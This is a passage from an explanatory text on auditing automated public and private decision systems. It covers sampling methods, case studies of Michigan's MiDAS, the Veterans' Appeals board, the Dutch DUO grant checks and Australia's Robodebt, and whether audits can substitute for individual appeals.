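A random sample of the whole class contains few members of small groups. Suppose 10,000 of the million claimants are self-employed, and the software gets 5 per cent of their claims wrong because it mishandles irregular income. A sample of 3,000 would include about 30 self-employed people, and the chance that all 30 decisions would be correct is 21 per cent.

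In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the class into groups and samples each one separately. Suppose they check 1,500 self-employed claimants and 1,500 others, and find 75 errors in the first group and 15 in the second. The rates are 5 per cent and 1 per cent. For the rate across the agency, the auditor has to weight each group by its real size:

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.04%.

Dividing all 90 errors by 3,000 would give 3 per cent, which is too high for the population because self-employed people make up a far larger share of the sample. Sampling more of them gives extra detail about that group, but halving the number of other claimants widens the margin of error for those claimants from 0.36 to 0.50 percentage points.

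The American unemployment audits group denied claims by the reason for denial: earning too little to qualify, how the person left their job, or something else. A specimen report from the U.S. Department of Labor, for an invented "State ZZ", shows how little a small sample can establish. Of 131 denials in the second group, one (0.76 per cent) was wrong. The report gives a margin of 1.48 points either way, so the range includes error rates below zero. A method designed for small counts would give a range of 0.02 to 4.2 per cent. In a group of 29,674 denials, that is about 6 to 1,200 people wrongly denied. Such samples are still useful as a warning, and NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief from an American workers' rights group, uses them as a first check on whether a state is wrongly denying claims.

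An audit that checks only the decisions the system was least sure about will miss its confident mistakes. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends an expert every decision below a confidence threshold, along with a random share γ of the rest. If γ is 1 per cent, each error found in the random checks counts as 100, because about 99 like it went unchecked. Such an error also raises the threshold sharply, so that the expert sees more cases. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly.

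The aim is to keep the share of errors that nobody checks close to a chosen target, α. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the actual share differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / N,

where N is the expected number of errors and η controls how far the threshold moves each time. This holds even if the system's confidence scores are worthless, although the expert then has to check far more cases. With γ and η both at 0.01, the difference is at most 2 percentage points after 10,000 errors. After 100 errors the formula gives 200 points, which guarantees nothing, and Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weaker when errors are rare. They designed it for checking decisions as a system makes them, but an auditor can weight errors in the same way afterwards. The proof assumes that the expert recognises every error, which no expert can do for a refused loan.

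### Michigan's re-review of fraud findings

The US state of Michigan redecided a whole class of benefit fraud cases. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency had used a computer system called MiDAS to find people guilty of fraud, often without an employee looking at the case. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for a review.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017). Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases. The agency then reviewed the 62,784 unappealed cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty.

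| Findings that nobody appealed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports a total of 43,928 reversals. The audit provides an error rate for decisions that people left unchallenged, which American health insurance statistics lack. Only about one finding in 14 had gone through an appeal. Even if all of those appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about a tenth of the findings that the agency eventually dropped.

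Many accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93 per cent, a figure from an earlier stage of the agency's review. The Associated Press (2017) reported in January of that year that the agency had reviewed 22,427 of the computer-only cases and reversed 20,965 of them. If those cases are among the 40,195 in the final count, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the remaining computer-only findings, which brought the rate for computer-only cases down to 85 per cent. The 93 per cent figure excludes cases that an investigator had handled, but Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* gives it as the error rate of the whole system.

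The agency put the total at roughly 50,000 cases in May 2017, and its August statement does not explain why this rose to 62,784.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, the agency had misinterpreted the wages that employers reported.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's earlier statement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains the mistake about wages. Employers reported what they had paid over a quarter, and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging shows them earning $500 every week, so they appear to have hidden earnings while claiming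 benefits.

This averaging was the reason for 72 per cent of the 6,872 reversals the agency had made by then in cases with some staff involvement. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Whether the audit counted a finding as wrong therefore depended on who had to prove what, and a reversal meant that the agency could not prove fraud. Without the weekly figures, the agency could hardly know whether the person had been overpaid either, so its claim about most of the reversals is difficult to check.

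Missing documents caused other errors. A Detroit Free Press investigation, published in Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found that MiDAS could not read some faxed documents and lacked some records from the agency's previous computer. Judges noticed the problems, and in April 2014 one threw out a fraud finding against a landscaping worker, blaming a "glitch" in MiDAS. The agency went on issuing computer-only findings for another 15 months. The data problems also affected people who lost benefits without being accused of fraud, but the re-review left them out because it covered only fraud findings.

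### Random checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

An audit can select its cases properly and still change nothing. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over disability and other benefits for veterans. Human judges make its decisions, without software playing the role it did in Michigan. For years, a team of full-time lawyers checked a random 5 to 10 per cent of the judges' draft decisions. If the team found a legal error, it sent the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before the veteran received it.

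The random selection created a natural experiment, because the checked and unchecked decisions were otherwise alike on average. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups across nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or on how often the court above the Board sent cases back. The lawyers saw the drafts before the Board issued them, so they had a better chance of preventing harm than an auditor who reviews decisions afterwards.

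Ho and colleagues blame the programme's design. It was supposed both to measure the Board's accuracy and to reduce reversals on appeal, and these aims conflicted. Every error the team recorded lowered the accuracy rate, which the Board reported to Congress as 91 to 95 per cent. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019), the Board kept the rate high by counting errors very leniently. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of error, the court still sent back nearly three-quarters of them. Veterans presumably appeal the more doubtful decisions, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the Board's decisions were faulty. David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the review office and came to suspect that its work was not helping veterans.

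The Board still checks random drafts. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023) presents an audit of the programme by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The Board's checkers looked only for errors that the Board considers "undebatable", and they told the judge about an error only if most of the team agreed. In the 2022 financial year they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the Board's newer appeals process, or 8.1 per cent. From this the GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions under that process may have contained an error.

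Judges were free to ignore the memos, and the Board did not track whether they corrected the errors. The court sent back all or part of more than 80 per cent of the cases that veterans appealed between 2019 and 2022. About three-quarters of its reasons for doing so concerned inadequate explanations, so many of those decisions may still have had the right result.

People can learn from a memo about their errors or disregard it, but to correct software, someone has to change the rule or the model. A single change can then correct every later decision of the same kind. However, a company that publishes its software's accuracy has as much reason as the Board did to define errors narrowly.

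### Who carries out the audit

Auditors who work for the operator usually have the most access and the least independence. ACUS describes this as a dilemma, because reviewers from the agency unit that makes the decisions understand the work but may have conflicts of interest, while outsiders are freer to criticise but know less, and the staff may not trust them.

| Auditor | Access | Independence |
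|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Usually full | Low: the operator employs it and can keep its findings private |
| Hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | Limited: the operator chooses it, pays it and sets its task |
| Public auditor | Often backed by law, but only to what the operator has kept | High |
| Journalist or researcher | Public documents and information requests | High |

Although Michigan's re-review was an internal audit, it produced figures that embarrassed the agency. Levin and the courts were watching, and the agency's new leaders had not been responsible for the original findings. The veterans' board faced no such outside pressure when it decided what counted as an error.

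Hired firms can be thorough, but the client decides what they examine. New York City's rules on hiring software rely on audits that employers or their suppliers commission. Michigan had a contractor, CSG Government Solutions, report on MiDAS in 2014. According to Government Technology, the two reports mostly praised the system's efficiency, but they also mentioned that documents behind older cases were often missing and that the scanning software was not fully connected to MiDAS. This warning came more than ten months before the agency stopped issuing computer-only findings.

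Michigan's auditor general looked for errors in the results of appeals and found in February 2016 that only 8 per cent of appeals over computer-determined fraud had upheld the finding, according to the Associated Press. By then the agency had already stopped making such determinations. Verma and colleagues warn that when an outside audit begins after a system has gone into use, harm can spread while the auditors work and the operator fixes the problems.

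Legal powers do not help if the records are missing. The GAO could not verify the veterans' board's accuracy rates for two of the four years it examined because the board had lost the original data on errors. When the board reconstructed the figures from old memos and emails, they did not match the rates it had reported. The GAO also found that a single official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked the result.

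Outsiders without legal powers of inspection have less evidence to work with. The Detroit Free Press obtained its evidence from freedom of information requests and judges' decisions, while state officials refused to explain how MiDAS had gone wrong. A journalist who suspected a private lender's software would have much less evidence, because private lenders are not subject to such requests and their customers' disputes rarely produce published judgments.

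An operator can also behave differently when it expects an audit. ACUS warns that officials may take more care with the kinds of cases they think reviewers will sample and less with the rest. Software would make this easy. A bank that knew an auditor would examine its March payments could loosen its fraud threshold that month to block fewer genuine customers, then tighten it again in April.

If an auditor announces in June that they will examine decisions from any month of the previous two years, the bank can no longer change how it treated those customers. It could still alter or omit records, so the auditor also has to check the records against hashes and logs that outsiders hold. In yearly audits, the auditor can keep the choice of months and groups secret until the decisions are in the log.

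Reviewers' behaviour can also change over time. ACUS describes how pressure to report better figures can make a review team more lenient, even if nobody changes the written standard. An auditor can test for this by mixing unannounced cases from earlier years into the team's work, without the original verdicts, and checking whether the team still finds the same errors.

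## From an audit finding to a remedy for each person

After an audit finds that a system made mistakes, the operator still has to correct each wrong decision. If the benefits agency's auditor traces all 30 errors in the sample of 3,000 to the same misread form, about 10,000 people probably received a wrong decision because of that form. Each of them benefits only once the agency has found them, changed their decision and paid them.

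### Six steps and how each can fail

| Step | What the agency has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Search its records for everyone who sent in the form | It has deleted some records, or the search misses some cases |
| Reopen | Withdraw decisions that nobody can appeal any more | The law treats them as final |
| Calculate | Decide each claim again and add up the missed payments | Old evidence is gone, and the change affects other benefits and debts |
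| Notify | Write to each person | People have moved, or take the letter for a scam |
| Pay | Transfer the money | The account has closed, the person has died, or the agency keeps the money to cover another debt |
| Correct | Tell every organisation that received the wrong result | The agency has no list of them, or they have passed the result on |

The losses add up. If each step works for 95 per cent of the people who completed the previous one, about 7,350 of the 10,000 will complete all six. At 90 per cent, about 5,300 will.

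Reopening decisions can fail for everyone affected at once. Most legal systems set a deadline for appeals, after which both sides can rely on the decision. Many let an authority reopen a final decision if something new comes to light. An audit's findings can count as new because the people affected had no way of knowing them beforehand.

The last step is to tell everyone who received the wrong data that it has been corrected. This is easy to forget because the agency's own records are already correct. If the agency told a credit bureau in 2020 that someone owed money, that person may still be refused loans after being refunded. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to inform everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

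### The Dutch student grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home. The difference is about €2,300 a year, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, an article on a university news site. Some students claim the larger grant while living at home.

From January 2012 to June 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, looked for these students in four steps, which the education minister described to parliament in Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024). Software gave every recipient a risk score. DUO's staff went through the list and chose whom to visit. An outside firm then visited the address or questioned the neighbours. Finally, DUO read the firm's report and decided whether to reclaim the grant, often with a fine. The software therefore influenced who came under suspicion, but it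 never took away a grant by itself.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, published the formula:

score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The distance is the one between the student's address and the parents'. The adjustment depends on registered ages and on how long the student has lived away, and is zero in these examples of students aged 21 or 22:

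| Student | Calculation | Score | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic vocational course, 3 km from parents | 1.2 × 65 | 78 | High |
| University, 3 km from parents | 0.8 × 65 | 52 | Medium |
| Basic vocational course, 30 km from parents | 1.2 × 20 | 24 | Low |

The formula doesn't include origin, but students on basic vocational courses and students who live near their parents are more likely to have a non-European migration background. According to ministry notes published with Ministerie van OCW's *Verzendversie Kamerbrief schadeafhandeling CUB* (2026), the risk factors were based largely on the staff's experience and common sense.

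### From lawyers' suspicions to audits

Students who appealed could dispute what had happened during their own home visit. Judges sometimes found that a visit had gone wrong, and DUO then changed its instructions for inspectors. DUO did not change how it chose students, because no student could see who else had been chosen.

Lawyers with many such clients could see more. In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported on 376 cases handled by 32 lawyers, and 97 per cent of the cases involved students with ethnic minority roots, according to DutchNews.nl's *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded*. The figure covers only students whom DUO had accused and who had found a lawyer, so it does not measure how unequal the checks were. The minister still stopped the risk scoring at once in response, and DUO has chosen students at random since then.

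DUO did not record its students' migration background, so auditors from the accounting firm PwC compared neighbourhoods instead. They found it plausible that DUO had checked applicants from areas with many residents of migrant origin more often than the risk profile warranted. In March 2024 the minister concluded that this was indirect discrimination and apologised. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without justification.

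Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then supplied better data by counting the students with a non-European migration background in each combination of education, age and distance. To protect students' privacy, it released only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and left out groups of fewer than ten. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-governmental organisation, used the data to compare these students with students of Dutch origin. The Ministerie van OCW reported that the software had labelled students with a non-European migration background high risk twice as often, and that staff had picked them for a home visit six times as often.

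So the human step made the disparity larger. The audit found no sign that individual officials had done this deliberately. Some of the increase may have come from their instructions to skip student housing and care institutions.

A disparity can be lawful if there is a good enough reason for it, so it also mattered whether the risk factors predicted misuse. This could be tested because DUO had visited random samples of students in 2014 and 2017. A student could not have tested it with only their own case file. Age and type of education were poor predictors. Distance had some predictive value, but only in certain ranges and only for students in higher education.

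Holstege and colleagues used the case to test a tool for auditors who have no data on origin. The tool repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar characteristics to find clusters that the system treats differently, then checks the differences on held-back data. It found three clusters among 214,599 students from 2014. DUO's software had labelled 50 per cent of the students in one cluster high risk, and 3 per cent in another.

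That contrast is unsurprising, because the tool sorted the students by the same three facts that DUO used to score them. Holstege and colleagues still needed the figures from Statistics Netherlands to connect the clusters with origin. From these they estimated that 41 per cent of the first cluster and 10 per cent of the other had a non-European migration background. An auditor can use the tool to decide where to look, but needs such figures to find out whom a rule disadvantages.

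### Reopening 10,000 decisions

On 29 October 2024 the district court of Overijssel held, in one student's appeal, that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because the selection that led to the check was discriminatory. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled the decision without having to settle where the student had lived.

Two weeks later the minister applied the same reasoning to everyone DUO had fined or ordered to repay, about 10,000 people. At that point about 80 students had cases pending and 23 had asked DUO to reopen a closed one, together about 1 per cent of the total. For most of the others, the decision was final. Dutch law requires an authority to reconsider a final decision on request if there are new facts the person could not have raised earlier, and the minister expected the audits to count as new facts. He chose not to wait for requests, partly because students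 would otherwise have had to go to court and partly because handling all the cases together would be cheaper.

The government set aside €61 million, with €47 million for repayments (about €4,700 per person) and €14 million for administration (about €1,400 per person). Some of the money goes to students who did cheat. The minister called this undesirable but saw no way to avoid it, since nobody can now establish where a student was living in 2014.

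Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* reports that the letters to students referred to an unjust decision without mentioning discrimination, and warned that repayment might take several years because DUO was calculating each person's amount individually.

DUO finished analysing the files in the summer of 2025 and began with the simplest cases that September. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) lists what complicates the remaining cases. Some former students are behind on their student loans, some have already had an objection partly upheld, and some have no current contact details on file. Correcting a decision can also create a new entitlement, since a student who now counts as having lived away from home on 1 October 2023 may qualify for a one-off energy payment. Staff with the right expertise are scarce, so DUO often has to hire from outside.

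Repayment doesn't make up for years of debt or distress. In April 2026 the government accepted liability for this damage too, and announced the following offers in Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026).

| Group | People | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited, no fine or repayment | About 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited, then fined or ordered to repay | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
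| Visited during trials in 2009–2012 | Up to 4,000 | Depends on whether DUO took action against them |

DUO doesn't have precise records of the people in the trials, so it cannot write to them and they have to come forward. A student who chooses an individual assessment permanently gives up the €2,000, has to prove their losses, and may end up with less. The government will pay for independent legal advice on the choice. DUO is handling the claims itself, although some students doubted that it would be objective.

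The scheme will cost about €80 million, roughly half of it for administration. With the €61 million from 2024, the total is €141 million, including about €54 million for administration. Hart van Nederland's *DUO moet studenten compenseren* reports that members of parliament asked whether the scheme also covers students who had actually committed fraud. The minister confirmed that it does, because the state had selected them unlawfully too.

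DUO expects to finish revising the decisions in 2028, 16 years after the first was made, and to settle the last damages claims in 2030. In June 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism cited DUO when it concluded that stepping in afterwards is not enough. According to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026), the commission advised the government to stop profiling people with data altogether.

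### Robodebt

In Australia, people who challenged their own debts in court ended a whole method of calculating debts without waiting for an audit. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax office records. It often had only the yearly figure, so it spread the income evenly over 26 fortnights, the same mistake Michigan's agency made with quarterly wages. If the average suggested that someone had been overpaid, the government demanded money back, and the recipient had to find old payslips to prove the figure wrong.

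People who challenged their debts before a tribunal sometimes won. In 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so the issue did not reach a court whose ruling would have bound the government in other cases, and the scheme continued.

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought two test cases in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, the government dropped Madeleine Masterton's debt, which left her with little to sue over. An operator can keep a doubtful method going for years by giving way to the few people who sue. In the second, the government conceded in November 2019 that averaging was not a valid basis for Deanna Amato's debt.

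The concession concerned the method, so it applied to every debt that rested on averaging. Nobody needed to estimate an error rate or work out which recipients had been overpaid first. Refunds began in July 2020, eight months after the concession. The Dutch court's reasoning was just as general, but DUO made its first repayments almost a year after the ruling.

The scale became clear in a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected. In his 2021 judgment approving a settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds. A public inquiry, the Robodebt Royal Commission, then uncovered new evidence of what officials had known, and the claimants took it back to court. In September 2025 the government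 agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. That would bring refunds and compensation to about A$1.34 billion, in addition to roughly A$1 billion in debts that people no longer have to pay.

### A disparity without a list of names

Neither remedy required anyone to show who would have been treated differently under a fair system, which often can't be shown. In a 2024 debate in the lower house of the Dutch parliament, then education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf said that the investigation had established unequal selection but had not looked at individual cases.

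Suppose two groups of 1,000 students break the rules equally often, and DUO visits ten students in the first group and 60 in the second. If DUO had visited the second group at the first group's rate, it would have visited about ten of them. About 50 of the 60 visits are therefore due to the disparity, but no one can tell from the totals which 50. If nothing else distinguishes the students, each of the 60 can claim only an 83 per cent chance (50/60) of being one of them.

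Being wrongly selected is also different from being wrongly penalised. One of the 50 may have been living with their parents all along, and one of the other ten may have lost a grant they were entitled to. The Dutch government could ignore both differences because the unlawful evidence tainted every decision in the class. But an employer whose software disadvantages women can't give the job to every woman it turned down, so it needs to know whose result would have changed.

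### Testing one decision at a time

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, a paper from August 2026, offers a way to find out. The auditor first divides the facts about each applicant into merit, such as education, and protected characteristics, such as sex and race, together with close stand-ins for them. The software then scores the applicant twice, once with the real data x and once with altered data x′, in which the protected characteristics are those of the advantaged group and everything else is unchanged. The difference is

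Δ = s(x) − s(x′).

The method counts a rejection as harmful if the applicant fails with x but would pass with x′. One woman in the test data scored 28.1 and was turned down, but with x′ she would have scored 66.3 and passed. The method also gives reasons, though these come from a simpler model. That model attributes about 21.5 points of her 38.2-point shift to sex, age and race, and leaves about 17 points unexplained.

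The paper's experiment used American census data rather than real applicants. It trained a simple model on that data and used a high income as a stand-in for getting through to the next stage. Of 14,653 decisions, 0.9 per cent, or about 130, were harmful rejections. In another 7 per cent, people passed who would have failed on the altered data.

Checking the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest shifts found 55 per cent of the harmful rejections, compared with 6 per cent for a random check. However, the method defines a harmful rejection by the same two scores, so an auditor who has both can list all 130 people without ranking anyone.

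Reversing every decision that the test flagged raised women's pass rate from 8 to 45 per cent of men's. American regulators generally treat anything below 80 per cent as a warning sign. The rest of the gap came through facts that the auditor had classed as merit, such as working hours, which differ between men and women. In a second test, on data about criminal defendants, correcting every case the method could find raised the corresponding ratio between Black and white people only from 65 to 70 per cent, leaving most of the disparity in place.

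The method requires access to the software version that made the decisions, and it assumes that changing someone's recorded sex and nothing else about them is a meaningful comparison. The model in the experiment received sex and race directly. Software that receives neither would give the same score twice and pass the test unless the auditor also changed the facts that stand in for sex and race, so the method also depends on the auditor identifying those facts correctly.

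DUO's formula, for example, has no field for origin, so changing a student's origin would not change the score. If the auditor treats type of education as a stand-in for origin, the vocational student who lives 3 km from home drops from 78 points to 52 when the entry changes to university, and is no longer high risk. If the auditor treats education as a legitimate factor, the student's score stays at 78 and the auditor finds nothing wrong.

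## When an audit can stand in for an individual challenge

DUO is repaying about 10,000 people, of whom only about 1 per cent had a case open when the minister decided to reopen them all. An operator might conclude from this that audits make individual challenges unnecessary. The argument would go:

1. The purpose of a challenge is to get a correct decision.
2. An audit corrects at least as many wrong decisions as challenges do.
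3. The people wronged receive the same remedy either way.
4. So an operator whose decisions are audited doesn't need to offer challenges.

The software at the benefits agency from the earlier sections decides a million claims and gets 10,000 wrong. Suppose 10,000 claimants appeal, and the 1,000 whose decisions were wrong win. An auditor also checks 3,000 claims at random, asks each claimant for evidence, and finds 30 errors. In 21 of them, the software misread the same form. In the other nine, the claimant knew something missing from the agency's records, for example that an employer had reported someone else's wages as theirs.

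### The value of being heard

Many lawyers would reject the claim that a challenge serves only to get a correct decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court ruled that officials had to hold a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues read the case as mainly about accuracy, since the court expected agencies to make fewer mistakes if they gave people the rights they would have in court. But the court also wrote of the country's commitment to people's dignity, and Lyons and colleagues report that researchers often cite dignity and autonomy as reasons to let people contest decisions.

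The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made a similar point in 1976, when he criticised the Supreme Court for judging procedures only by their costs and the errors they prevent. But he also saw a role for audits, and in 1974 had urged agencies to adopt a "quality assurance system". His argument, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) summarises it, was that fair hearings alone would not make decisions accurate.

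A hearing may also protect people from being singled out. *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing* traces the right to an older American doctrine against "class legislation", through which courts enforced the principle that laws should be general.

Being heard matters most to people whom an audit cannot help. A claimant whose refusal the auditor corrects probably won't mind that nobody held a hearing. But an auditor would confirm the refusals of the 9,000 people who appeal and lose without asking them anything, whereas in an appeal they can answer the agency's reasons and find out why their answer failed.

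The usual reply is that hearings at this scale cost too much and often achieve little. An appeal does little for a person's dignity if nobody reads it. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many had trouble finding out how to appeal, and some never got an answer.

Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), in *The New Due Process*, describe the same problem in American state courts, which receive about 98 per cent of the country's civil cases. In most cases a bank, landlord, debt buyer or government agency, nearly always with a lawyer, faces a person without one. The defendants have most of the rights listed in *Goldberg* but can't use them, and many lose by default.

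The cost of hearings depends on how many people ask for one. If each of the agency's 10,000 appeals takes three hours, the total is 30,000 hours, or a year's work for about 18 people. Re-reviewing all one million claims would take about 200 people a year, so appeals can be much cheaper. The cost argument against hearings is stronger for very small decisions. If a three-hour hearing costs £150, few banks would hold one over a £5.50 payment.

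### Facts that only the person has

Once the auditor has found the misread form, the agency can search for it and correct about 7,000 decisions. Appeals correct only 1,000, so the audit passes the test of correcting at least as many errors.

The audit misses some errors that appeals would correct. About 3,000 decisions are wrong because of facts missing from the records, so no search of the records will find them. If people are equally likely to appeal whatever caused the mistake, appeals would correct about 300 of these. Without appeals, those 300 people would keep their wrong decisions, even though the audit helped 7,000 others. The audit can replace appeals only if it corrects every error they would correct, and correcting more errors in total is not enough.

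The auditor could ask people for the missing facts, as happened with the 3,000 in the sample. To find the remaining cases, the auditor would have to write to all million claimants. This would in effect offer everyone a challenge, except that the agency would start the process.

American law has moved a little in this direction. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), a father faced jail for not paying child support. The Supreme Court held that the state did not have to give him a lawyer but did have to provide substitute safeguards. According to Marcus and colleagues, judges in such cases must themselves ask whether the parent can afford to pay, and courts must help people without lawyers understand what is at stake. A state can therefore replace one safeguard with another, but in *Turner* the court still had to obtain facts that only the father could supply.

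### Who receives the remedy

The agency can find 7,000 of the people affected only because one visible fault caused the mistakes in their cases. If the 10,000 mistakes had been unrelated, the audit would have helped almost nobody, while 1,000 people would still have won their appeals.

Even the people an audit finds may get less than they would from a challenge. An audit can show that the agency owes someone £3,000, but not that the person was evicted because the money didn't come, since the agency's files don't record that loss. This is probably why two remedies for whole groups also allowed for individual review. Bank of America's customers could ask for one on top of their standard payments, and the Dutch government lets students choose an individual assessment.

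Even if an audit corrected every error this year and the agency paid everyone in full, it would not follow that audits can replace the right to appeal. Next year the agency might cut the audit's budget or hire a more lenient auditor. A person with a right to appeal could still use it without waiting for the audits to improve.

### The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) established the test that American courts generally use to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. George Eldridge had been receiving disability benefits. In 1972 the government stopped them on the basis of medical reports and a questionnaire he had filled in. He could reply in writing and have a full hearing later, but he argued that the hearing should come first, as in *Goldberg*. The Supreme Court disagreed after weighing three factors:

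- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Disability benefits don't depend on being poor, so the court thought Eldridge less likely to be left destitute than someone on welfare. The decision to stop his benefits rested mainly on doctors' reports, so an oral hearing would do little to improve it. He would also get back payments if he later won. Giving everyone a hearing before their benefits stopped would have been expensive.

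The two sides disagreed about how often such decisions were wrong. Officials had reversed 58.6 per cent of the appealed decisions in one class, but only 3.3 per cent of decisions overall. The court relied on neither figure. As with American health insurance, the statistics gave little indication of how many unappealed decisions were wrong, which a random audit could have measured.

An audit could also count as a substitute safeguard. One way to express the test is that the government should offer an extra procedure if

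(p₀ − p₁) × L > C,

where p₀ is the chance of a wrong decision without the procedure, p₁ is the chance with it, L is what a wrong decision costs the person, and C is the cost of the procedure per case. Courts weigh these things without calculating them, but the formula helps to show what an audit changes.

At £150 each, the benefits agency's 10,000 appeals cost £1.5 million and correct 1,000 decisions, or £1,500 per correction. If the agency first corrects the 7,000 misread forms, 700 of the appellants no longer need to appeal. The other 9,300 appeals cost £1.395 million and correct 300 decisions, or £4,650 per correction. If a wrong refusal costs a claimant £3,000, the appeals are worth their cost before the audit but not after it. If it costs £10,000, they are worth it either way.

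On this reasoning, an audit can replace appeals when little is at stake. It clearly could not have replaced appeals of Michigan's fraud findings, because people faced heavy penalties, the agency later dropped most of the findings, and its files could not show whether someone had meant to deceive it.

*Mathews* gives limited support to abolishing challenges. The dispute was about when Eldridge should have a hearing, and he kept his right to one, although people typically waited more than a year for the result. The test also binds only governments and, as Mashaw objected, leaves out the value of being heard.

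### Hearings and management in mass adjudication

American federal agencies now decide more cases than all the federal courts combined. Ames and colleagues argue that the rights created by *Goldberg* have not made these decisions accurate enough. The main academic response has been to follow Mashaw and rely on better management, and many agencies have set up quality assurance programmes. Ames and colleagues used internal documents and interviews with senior officials to study how these programmes developed at three agencies. They found that the agencies had struggled for years to balance speed against quality and were often unclear about what the programmes were for.

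They conclude from this history, and from the failed checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, that internal management can't replace outside control. They think the Board used its programme mainly to reassure Congress. They don't think courts can solve the problem by imposing more procedure either. They propose combining outside intervention, oversight by the people with a stake in the decisions, and management within the agency. They base their detailed recommendations on a pilot that Ames designed while working at the Board.

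The test of quality assurance covers only one programme, and judges were free to ignore its memos. An audit with the power to reopen cases might do better. But an agency that abolished appeals and kept a programme like the Board's would give up a safeguard for almost no benefit.

Marcus and colleagues also want more than one safeguard. Under their "mediated adversarialism", each person keeps the right to present a case. Judges should also look for relevant facts when someone has no lawyer, an idea from the judge Henry Friendly. Courts should monitor their own errors and redesign the procedures that cause them, an idea from Mashaw. The proposal is about human judges, but if the benefits agency applied it, the agency would search for the misread form and ask claimants what the file lacks.

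### Douek and Klonick on content moderation

The argument for audits over appeals is most developed for social media platforms, which make enormous numbers of decisions. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) argues that since platforms will always make mistakes, the question is which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. A platform that makes its filter stricter removes more harmful posts and more harmless ones. Someone whose post was removed can show that the filter wrongly removed it, but a single appeal can't establish whether the filter is too strict overall.

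In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that lawmakers wrongly picture moderation as a series of court cases about individual posts, and so give users more and more rights of appeal. She calls the result "accountability theatre" because companies make the important decisions earlier, when they design their rules and software. Ari Waldman, who reviewed an earlier version for Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, argues that restoring one post as a remedy doesn't change the training or design that led to its removal.

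Douek's proposals include yearly moderation plans, compliance reports, quality assurance and audits, with a government agency to oversee them. Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, accepts that appeals often come too late and offer too little, and that single cases are a poor way to change a system. But she denies that earlier scholars ignored the system, and calls the choice between individual and systemic oversight a false one, since individual decisions are part of the system. At Facebook, for instance, human reviews of user-reported posts also helped to change the automatic filters.

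Klonick doubts that audits would avoid becoming theatre. She cites research by Ethan Bernstein, who found that closer observation in a factory could lead workers to hide what they were doing. A platform could likewise learn to produce good reports. Waldman has a similar worry, although he supports Douek's approach. Klonick's other main objection is that a government agency with the power to judge the "quality" of moderation could use that power to censor people. This objection is specific to speech, since an agency that audits card payments has no such opportunity.

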